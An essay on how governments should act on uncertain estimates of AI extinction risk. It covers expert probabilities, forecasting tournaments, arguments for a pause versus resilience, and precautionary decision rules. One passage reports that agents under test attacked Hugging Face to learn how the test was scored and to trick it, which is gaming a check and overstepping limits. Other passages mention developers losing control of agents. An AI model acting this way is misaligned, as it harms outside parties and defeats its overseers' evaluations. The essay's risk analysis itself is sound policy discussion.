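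The most quoted figures of this autumn came from individuals. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The newspaper's summary changed this to "this decade", which ends several years sooner. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. When a Swedish newspaper polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts in November, three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60% to 80%. Omni's *Forskare är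 splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others called the evidence very weak, and some said too little is known to give any figure. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover. According to TVW, he sees "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because people will get all their information through AI.

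These people are partly answering different questions. Williams's 70% assumes that governments do nothing, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the world would be after a government acted. Asking AI systems for a second opinion doesn't help either. Researchers put the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got an answer of 10%, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes polls of experts.

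### Why discussion has not settled it

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument would bring people's estimates closer together when they all answered the same questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar and the institute described, took 89 experts and 80 superforecasters through four stages of forecasting and debate between June and October. Participants could earn money by persuading others. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, reports the results. Hardly anyone changed their mind. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

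Of the dangers in the tournament, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to a summary at Longterm Wiki. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Knowledge about AI alone would hardly explain this pattern, so a person's general outlook probably explains part of the gap.

A follow-up study paired skeptics, who put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, with worried forecasters, who put it at 25%. Lohn (2026) uses this 250-fold difference in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* to illustrate how little agreement there is. The two groups' discussions did not resolve the difference, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that the study traced many of their disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

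New evidence may not produce agreement quickly either, even among people who reason perfectly. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their odds that a claim is true by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The skeptic's 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, which become 10 to 999, or about 1%. The worried forecaster's 25% is odds of 1 to 3, which become 10 to 3, or about 77%. Both now consider catastrophe more likely, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. To bring the skeptic up to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely in the dangerous world, and most incidents are much more ambiguous than that.

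It also isn't obvious whose agreement a government should wait for. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball objects that the press assumes the people who make AI must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed" in the coverage. People who build language models know something about how the models behave, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how laboratories synthesize viruses, how armies guard weapons and how governments respond to emergencies. An AI engineer may know little about any of these. A government that waited for all the relevant specialists to agree might never get that agreement.

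### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard these probabilities altogether. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways a forecaster could supply one: past cases, a theory, or a personal record of good forecasts.

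Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. There is no such class for extinction by AI. People have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and large accidents, but none of these shows how likely it is that someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

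A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. From these they can extrapolate how often large ones occur, and they can estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, for which nobody has a comparable theory. The situation hasn't improved since the essay appeared. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that there aren't even clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems kept designing better AI systems.

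That leaves the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can use it to detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event, while forecaster G also knows it but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Suppose also that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that judges use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need to make about a trillion forecasts before F, the better forecaster, had a 95% chance of the better score.

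The figure of a trillion questions is correct for the case they describe, but that case makes the test needlessly hard. F and G answer different sets of questions, so luck affects their results far more than the tiny difference in skill does, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. If both answered the same questions, around 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions were about events rarer than 1%, about a thousand would be enough. An even simpler check is to take 300 unrelated events to which G gives 1%. If G is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens, by the same arithmetic that applies to software tests.

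It is possible to catch someone who exaggerates rare events in general, but much harder to show that a person who forecasts rare floods and coups well can also forecast extinction, because extinction has no reference class. This is the stronger part of the argument, and nobody seems to have a good answer to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. That is plausible, but many AI researchers earn their living from the technology, which puts pressure on them to give lower estimates. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related criticism in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable,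 or they resemble religious arguments. Nobody would be alive to confirm a prediction of extinction, but people can test many of the steps that could lead to it, such as whether AI can help an amateur make a virus.

A government still has to decide whether to restrict AI even if it refuses to estimate the risk. Suppose a restriction costs $100 billion and would halve the probability of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. If p is the probability without the restriction, the expected benefit is half of p times $10 trillion, which equals the cost when p is 2%. A government that goes only by expected costs therefore acts as if p were below 2% when it rejects the restriction and above 2% when it adopts it, even if it never estimates p. In their argument about legitimacy, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable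 people can reject. The same objection applies to leaving AI alone, because the belief that AI is safe enough for that is also controversial, and people who reject it have to live with the danger anyway.

This reply shows that governments can't avoid a judgment, but it doesn't improve the available estimates. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament said 0.38%, while the median researcher in the newest AI Impacts survey said 10%. Those figures fall on opposite sides of the 2% threshold, so a government couldn't use them to settle the decision in this example.

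Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University proposes asking experts for more than one number. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, because one side has a star, and at most 4 in 6, because two sides are blank, though you might guess 1 in 3 from the sides you have seen. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the higher one Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

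Two experts can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% while knowing very different amounts. One might have evidence that supports catastrophe with a weight of 0.25 and safety with a weight of 0.75, leaving no ignorance. The other might assign 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to safety, and 0.996 to "don't know", which also gives 25% because 0.001 is a quarter of 0.004. More research would be pointless for the first expert but could change almost everything for the second. Lohn would therefore have officials ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. They could then see when a precise-looking number is mostly a guess, though they would still have to decide what to do.

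### The price of waiting

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general version of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but can't foresee its harms. Once the harms are obvious, so many businesses, laws and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have restricted cars easily, but hardly anyone could have predicted smog and suburbs that people can't leave without driving. By 1960 the problems were visible, but restricting cars was much harder because the suburbs had already been built around them.

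The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar evidence dilemma, but the main difficulty there is that AI may advance faster than researchers can gather evidence about it. Collingridge's harms are also ones that a society can eventually correct if it pays enough, for example by building railways or removing lead from gasoline. Nobody could correct extinction or a permanent loss of control, so the usual advice to watch and adjust would not work for those harms.

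Neither dilemma shows that early restrictions are right, since a government may choose the wrong ones. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse, and both sides can cite his advice. Supporters of a pause say that a government can lift it but can't undo a catastrophe. Opponents reply that governments rarely give back new powers, so a pause is harder to reverse than it looks.

Governments don't always wait for experts to agree. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off limits to all foreign nationals. The order didn't count toward the forecast because the models were already out, but it shows that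 officials will sometimes intervene while experts still disagree. They then have to decide which measures make sense before experts agree on how likely the danger is.

### Irving's case for a pause

Geoffrey Irving was until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now has the same post at Resolution, a nonprofit research organization. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He says he isn't claiming precision, and uses the figure to mean that several fundamental disputes about the future and safety of AI are unresolved. He expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, and thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

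This argument holds without the 50% figure, as long as the danger is serious, the disputes will outlast the time available, and a pause would do some good. Irving has a reason for expecting the disputes to last. In an interview recorded in June, which Reed summarizes, he predicted a crucial "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, even good evidence about today's models will be of little use for understanding those models, and the disputes will be hard to settle before someone builds them. According to the same summary, nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work.

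But if researchers can settle the disputes only by building the dangerous systems, they won't settle them during a pause either, and it is hard to see how the pause would end. A pause makes more sense if researchers can use the time to find out which safety methods deserve trust, and Irving's own organization works on neglected research of this kind. So he has to believe that researchers are unlikely to resolve the disputes at the current pace but fairly likely to resolve enough of them during a pause. These views are consistent, but the second needs its own evidence, and there is little of it.

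*‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), an opinion column in the Irish Times, reaches a similar conclusion without any estimate. It argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risks are unknown but draw nearly the opposite conclusion.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, with effects that will arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. After Edison opened his first central power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people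 worked before they gained much from it.

They expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had been using whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that came too late to be useful. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, which gives society time to adapt.

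If this is right, a halt would do a lot of damage for little benefit. In a follow-up that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan list three features of "extraordinary" measures: they restrict activities because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burden companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, and bypass normal lawmaking, for example through emergency declarations. In their view, the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also fear that a government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation will have to control one product after another as AI improves, and that a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could undo all of it.

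As an alternative, Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Society didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them too. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to provide similar defenses for hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder for an attacker to turn a design into a virus. These measures help even if the danger doesn't come from AI. *AI as Normal Technology* also makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. According to the follow-up, people on both sides support transparency rules,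 audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

A January 2026 essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research center at Elon University, calls all other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and demands an international ban on more powerful systems. Resilience can't help after extinction, but it can make extinction less likely. If a misaligned AI needed a laboratory to make a virus for it, a company that screened its orders could stop the plan. It is harder to say which defenses would work against a system better than people at finding ways around them. The May essay deals mainly with misuse by humans and doesn't answer this question.

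Resilience is also hard to put into practice, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit. It requires many agencies, companies and local governments to work together, and the two call the US government's efforts so far underwhelming. A government that rejects a pause in favor of resilience but doesn't fund it has chosen to do nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every kind of delay, since they accept that testing models before release can give defenders time to prepare.

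### What would count as evidence for each side

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. A government can still look for where the two sides expect different things to happen.

Ordinary economic statistics are a poor test of the danger. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that US growth was about average and unemployment below 5%, which fits their prediction that AI will change the labor market slowly. But they also point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for companies to reorganize. Irving expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet, so neither these figures nor a few years without a disaster would be strong evidence against him.

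Losses from cybercrime are a better test of resilience. They reached nearly $21 billion in the United States in 2025, about twice the 2022 total, according to FBI figures cited by the Forecasting Research Institute. For 2028, the institute's median expert expects $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. If AI improved rapidly and losses stayed near $35 billion, that would suggest defenders can keep up, while losses far above $50 billion despite serious spending on defense would suggest they can't. Either result would still be better evidence about criminals than about misaligned AI.

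About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test, and some 700 of them joined in an attack on Hugging Face in July, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to trick it, SMARTmania reports. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise primarily from deployment rather than development, so the speed of progress in AI methods has no direct bearing on AI's impact. The agents attacked an outside company while their developer was still testing them, which counts against that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they would expect one break-in, of a kind security experts know how to deal with, from a normal technology with careless operators. That reply would be much weaker if such incidents became more harmful with each generation of models despite developers' improved barriers.

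The most useful test of Irving's view would be for outsiders to try safety methods on one generation of models and then, unchanged, on the next. If the methods kept working on models that were better than their human supervisors at the task, there would be less reason to expect a phase shift, and the case for an immediate pause would be weaker. If the methods suddenly failed once the models overtook their supervisors, that would be strong evidence for his view, and it would be better to find this out on a narrow task in a closed laboratory.

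## When does a precautionary principle call for a halt?

Many people propose the precautionary principle as a way for governments to decide how far to go when they act before experts agree. The name covers a family of rules, most of which don't require anyone to stop anything. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes how scholars divide each rule into a condition about harm, a condition about knowledge and a recommended precaution. Changing any of these parts produces a different rule. Three well-known versions come from environmental declarations.

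| Version | What triggers it | What it requires | What that would mean for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | No postponing cost-effective measures for lack of full scientific certainty | Governments can't refuse to act merely because nobody has proved the danger |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Threats of harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity | Developers have to make the case for safety |
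| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Possible harmful effects that people don't fully understand | The activity should not proceed | Training stops |

The Rio Declaration contains the standard weak form, which only bars governments from using a lack of proof of danger as a reason to do nothing about AI. A government that funds safety research or makes developers test their models has complied, even if it lets them go on training. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds weak forms unobjectionable, since people sensibly buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. Supporters of a halt can cite the Rio version against opponents who demand proof of catastrophe, but they still have to show that a halt would be cost-effective.

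Only a strong form of the precautionary principle demands a halt by itself. The World Charter for Nature contains one, which says that activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Developers find out what a frontier model does by training it, so this rule would halt frontier training at once, without any estimate of the danger or the benefits. The Wingspread Statement is also strong, because it puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. A "precautionary measure" could be as mild as monitoring, but if developers have to prove safety before they continue, and can't, they have to stop.

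A precautionary principle that requires a halt whenever a technology's effects are not fully understood would require many halts besides one on frontier AI. Nobody fully understood in advance what the telephone or antibiotics would do to society. People who want a rule that would stop frontier AI but would have allowed the telephone have therefore looked for one that applies only to catastrophes.

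### Maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a rule, based on maximin, in 2006. Sunstein quotes his example in the essay on Knightian uncertainty. Option A either pays you $100 or gets you shot. Option B either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. You have no idea of the probabilities. Under maximin, you compare only the worst outcomes, and since being shot is worse than a slap, you choose B.

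B would be less attractive if you knew the odds. Sunstein points out that if A paid out 99.99999% of the time and B almost always ended in a slap, A might be the better choice. It also matters that the extra $50 isn't worth much to most people.

Gardiner took most of his conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* to work out what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares "very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Gardiner added that the threats have to be realistic, so that people needn't guard against every imaginable disaster. He thinks running the risk is foolhardy if all these conditions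 hold.

### Do the conditions hold for frontier AI?

The condition about unacceptable outcomes is the easiest to meet. Almost everyone would count human extinction or a permanent loss of control as unacceptable, including people who think neither will happen.

It is more debatable whether reliable probabilities are absent. Experts' estimates differ widely, and nobody can show which are closest to the truth. But if the evidence at least confines the probability to a range, governments face bounded uncertainty, and this condition is only partly met.

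Gardiner's condition that probabilities be unknown is hard to combine with his requirement that threats be realistic. As Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made a rough judgment of its probability. Gardiner's principle therefore applies only to threats that people understand well enough to take seriously but not well enough to assign probabilities to. AI plausibly fits, since many leading researchers fear a catastrophe and developers have already lost control of their agents for short periods. But Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics program at the University of Texas, questions whether the scientific evidence about AI is good enough to trigger the precautionary principle, because experts disagree so strongly about both the benefits and the dangers.

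The main dispute is about gains. Under a halt, the guaranteed minimum would be roughly today's world, including the AI people already use. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with that, but someone with an incurable disease probably wouldn't be. Sunstein says eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He doubts that regulators in real disputes can ever care as little about gains as Rawls's condition requires.

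Supporters of a halt can reply that a pause only postpones the gains. That is true for society as a whole, but not for patients who die during the pause. How much the delay matters depends on how long it lasts. Supporters can also propose a narrower halt. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would hold back only the benefits that require larger models, though nobody knows how great those benefits are.

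Gardiner's own treatment of climate change suggests another reply. He accepts that cutting emissions is expensive but considers the cost manageable, especially compared with what climate change might do. On that reading, the gains from AI only have to be small compared with the worst outcome. This makes the condition much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Almost anything is small compared with extinction, so the condition would hardly ever exclude a case in which extinction was possible, and Gardiner's principle would be far less moderate than it looks.

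Steel's summary of Gardiner's principle includes another condition, which is that the precaution must ensure the catastrophe won't happen. A halt on frontier AI might not do that, because a country could refuse to join or a laboratory could cheat. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on maximin alone, because if extinction through AI remains possible under a halt, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. An imperfect halt may still be worthwhile if it makes extinction much less likely, but that argument requires comparing probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

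### Sunstein's objections to maximin

Sunstein's mildest objection is that Gardiner's rule is trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay. Steel similarly argues that many decision rules recommend a precaution that is certain to work and costs almost nothing, so this easy case doesn't show which rule to follow in a hard one. Even an obvious rule can be useful, because governments do neglect cheap precautions, but a halt on frontier AI wouldn't be cheap.

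Economists have often objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of a worse outcome. Suppose the first of two options offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of something terrible. The second offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Someone following maximin would choose the second option, which seems absurd.

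Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken. The example sounds absurd because it supplies probabilities, and maximin is meant for people who have none. Someone who turns down excellent odds may be infinitely risk-averse, but the charge doesn't apply to someone who has no idea what the odds are. The objection regains some force under bounded uncertainty. If regulators knew that the probability of a terrible outcome was between 0.02% and 0.05% and still followed maximin, they would be ignoring how low the whole range is. Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, but he adds that we are living with some of these exotic cases.

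He is more worried about what maximin can make people give up, and illustrates this with two options whose probabilities nobody knows.

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | −5 |
| Bold | 15 | −6 |

Maximin favors the cautious option because its worst outcome is −5 rather than −6. Sunstein says this isn't enough to justify the choice, which also depends on what the numbers mean. If the step from −5 to −6 hardly matters and the step from 10 to 15 matters a lot, the bold option looks better. If the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin is much more attractive.

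Some algebra shows how much depends on the size of the worst outcome. Suppose that the numbers measure how good or bad each outcome is, and that the worst outcome has the same probability p under either option. The expected values are then:

Cautious: 10(1 − p) − 5p = 10 − 15p

Bold: 15(1 − p) − 6p = 15 − 21p

The two options have equal expected value when p, the probability of the worst outcome, is 5/6, so the cautious option has the higher expected value only if p is above about 83%. If the bold option's worst outcome is −L instead of −6, where L is any large loss, its expected value becomes 15 − (15 + L)p, and the cautious option is better whenever p is greater than 5/L. If L is 600, that threshold is about 0.8%. If L is 6 million, it is less than one in a million. When the possible loss is big enough, maximizing expected value leads to the same choice as maximin, unless the loss is extremely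 improbable.

A large enough gain has the opposite effect. If the bold option's worst outcome is −600 but its best is 510 instead of 15, the threshold rises from 0.8% to about 46%. Sunstein calls such possible gains "miracles" and, in his 2020 article *Maximin*, describes them as a possible mirror image of worst-case scenarios. If people should take a catastrophe seriously even when they can't give its probability, it is hard to see why they should ignore an equally uncertain cure for most diseases.

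He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, as well as lesser but still very bad dangers, some with a 90% chance of occurring. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on removing one or two of the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for the dangers that are almost certain. A government that spends heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe has less to spend on preventing pandemics.

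Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense under Knightian uncertainty when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers hugely larger gains, and following the rule doesn't cause extremely significant losses. A halt that held would meet the condition about worst cases, since the alternative could end in extinction, but it is doubtful that it would meet the conditions about gains and losses. Sunstein says that no simple rule will do in the hardest cases and people have to use judgment. He still considers it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as an example, though such measures needn't include a halt.

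### Ruin

The threshold 5/L gets smaller as the possible loss grows. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the same idea as a general safety rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He complains that critics of worries about AI often overlook this rule, and discusses a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

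Price suggests using commercial aviation to judge how improbable a catastrophe must be for the risk to be acceptable. There are roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100, 0.38%, is about 38,000 times as high. By Price's standard, then, even the estimates of people who are relatively unworried about AI are too high to ignore. A flight lasts a few hours and the forecast runs to 2100, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so wide that a fairer comparison would probably lead to the same conclusion.

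Price's rule determines when a danger deserves attention, which is a much lower standard than the one for a halt. Airlines respond to the possibility of a crash with inspections and checklists, and keep flying. Price's main example does involve a delay. In 1986, engineers warned that the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger's rockets might fail in cold weather, and their managers at first recommended postponing the launch. NASA officials objected, the managers gave way, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. But the engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather, and supporters of an AI pause can't yet name a condition that is as easy to check.

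In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go much further. They argue that ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible, is a different kind of problem from ordinary harm. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, can't keep playing to win it back. When the possible harm is ordinary, they would weigh it against the benefits. But when an activity might bring ruin to the whole world, they want people to avoid it unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe.

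One argument for precaution is that small risks add up when they are repeated. If an action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each time someone takes it, the chance of surviving n rounds is 0.9999^n, so the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 rounds and more than 99% after 50,000. Each round looks acceptable, and the argument for accepting one applies equally to the next. This reasoning fits frontier AI fairly well, because developers keep training new generations of models. If each generation had a 1% chance of causing ruin, ten generations would have a combined chance of nearly 10%.

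Repeated risk makes ruin inevitable only if the danger from each new generation of models doesn't shrink fast enough. If the first generation had a 1% chance of causing ruin and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the total would stay below 2% however many generations followed. Supporters of continued development can say that safety research will make each generation less dangerous, while opponents expect more capable models to be more dangerous. The repetition argument doesn't settle this disagreement, but it shows that a developer should have to defend the whole series of models it plans to build, not just the next one.

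Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever and that its harm is therefore infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which finite gains can't offset. This is the weakest part of their case. If humanity would otherwise have lasted a very long but finite time, the loss is enormous but finite. The argument also makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin as bad as a 50% chance. And by the same reasoning, AI's benefit would be infinite too if it helped to prevent a pandemic that would have wiped out humanity.

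The argument is more convincing if it doesn't treat ruin as infinitely bad. Ruin is much worse than its immediate death toll suggests because it also removes every later chance to recover, and direct evidence of it would come too late to use. Taleb and colleagues add that doubt about the models scientists use to predict harm is a reason for more caution. If forecasters are less reliable than they think, the danger may be much greater or much smaller than they say, but these possibilities don't cancel out when a mistake in one direction is irreversible.

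Their rule is narrower than the strong forms of the principle in the environmental declarations, because it covers only harm that can spread through a whole system. They leave small-scale nuclear energy to ordinary risk management, since an accident would stay local. By the same test, a program that reads X-rays falls outside the rule, because a hospital can switch it off. A frontier model that could copy itself between computers, or whose files anyone can download, is a much better candidate for the rule.

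Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to genetically modified crops, which they want governments to restrict severely, and don't discuss AI. They compare arguing for these crops on the grounds of hunger to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Sunstein, writing ten years later, says that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look "badly out of date" as examples of where to apply maximin. Taleb and colleagues could answer that years without ruin prove little, since most rounds of Russian roulette also end well. That is fair, but it means that experience can hardly ever show that they were wrong to apply their rule to a technology. Anyone who applies the rule to AI needs to explain why AI is more like a real case of ruin than crops have been so far.

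### Does the principle also forbid the halt?

The best-known objection to strong precaution is that it leads to paralysis. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. For example, strict testing protects patients from dangerous drugs but keeps useful ones from those who need them, and a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal.

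Sunstein uses arsenic in American drinking water to show that the cost of a precaution can itself be dangerous. A stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually, or more than 100 in the worst case. But spending money makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million. At $7 million, the stricter limit would cause about 29 deaths a year, far more than the low estimate of six lives saved. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, and researchers dispute whether the effect exists. But a rule against anything that might kill people would forbid both the arsenic and the stricter limit.

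A halt on frontier AI is open to the same objection. It might delay medicines, leave hospitals with weaker defenses against criminals who already have powerful models, or hand the lead to developers who ignore it. Nobody fully understands these effects, so the World Charter's rule would forbid the halt as well as the training. Sunstein thinks people often overlook this because they feel losses more strongly than missed gains and worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones. For example, a death caused by a new drug is much more noticeable than a death that occurred because a drug came five years late.

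Price's rule easily withstands this objection. It requires people to pay attention to everything that could go badly wrong, but it doesn't require them to stop, so it doesn't lead to paralysis. They can pay attention to the dangers of AI and of a halt at the same time.

Critics object that a precautionary person couldn't even cross the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that pedestrians look before they cross, and that one person's death in traffic doesn't spread to everybody else. Their rule covers only ruin, so it doesn't restrict ordinary life or most innovation, and it doesn't treat a medicine delayed by a halt the same way as extinction. But they have no good answer if the halt itself might lead to ruin, for example by leaving the most dangerous research to the least careful developers. The expected harm would then be infinite with or without a halt.

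They also warn against preventing ruin by adding something new to a system, because the addition may create its own dangers, and they usually prefer to remove the source of the threat. Stopping the training of frontier models fits this advice better than building a powerful AI to guard against other AIs. But a worldwide halt would also require adding inspectors and some authority to punish violations.

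Philosophers have tried several ways to keep the precautionary principle from leading to paralysis. Some propose a minimum standard of evidence, so that far-fetched dangers don't count. Steel thinks this is inadequate, because the harm from a precaution may meet the same standard. Per Sandin suggests interpreting the principle in context. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, and in that context resistant bacteria are not the danger at issue. Steel replies that nobody is justified in ignoring a plausible and significant harm just because their attention is elsewhere, and Holm argues in *Reply to Sandin* that taking the context fully into account doesn't remove the paralysis.

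Others appeal to the idea that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. This might seem to favor a halt, since an AI company that stops training merely refrains from something dangerous. But Steel points out that regulation is itself an action by the government. If a government orders a halt and patients die for lack of a treatment, it has arguably caused harm, whereas letting companies continue would only have been a failure to prevent harm. The distinction therefore doesn't help a government decide whether to order a halt, though it may help a company decide whether to stop voluntarily.

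Steel's own answer is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should correspond to the danger. Proportionality has two parts, according to a review of his book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The first, consistency, means that if a version of the principle recommends a precaution, the same version must not also recommend against it. Two possible rules for AI show how this works:

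- "Stop any activity that might cause serious economic or medical harm." Frontier training might do that, but so might a halt. The rule recommends the halt and also forbids it, so it fails the test.
- "Stop any activity if there is credible evidence that it could cause human extinction." If the evidence about frontier training is credible, the rule recommends a halt. It also forbids the halt only if there is credible evidence that halting could cause extinction.

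The extinction rule may pass, but only if its supporters apply the same standard of evidence to the dangers of AI and the dangers of a halt. If they accept a plausible story about misaligned AI, they can't demand hard proof that a halt would be dangerous. Their opponents must also apply one standard to both dangers.

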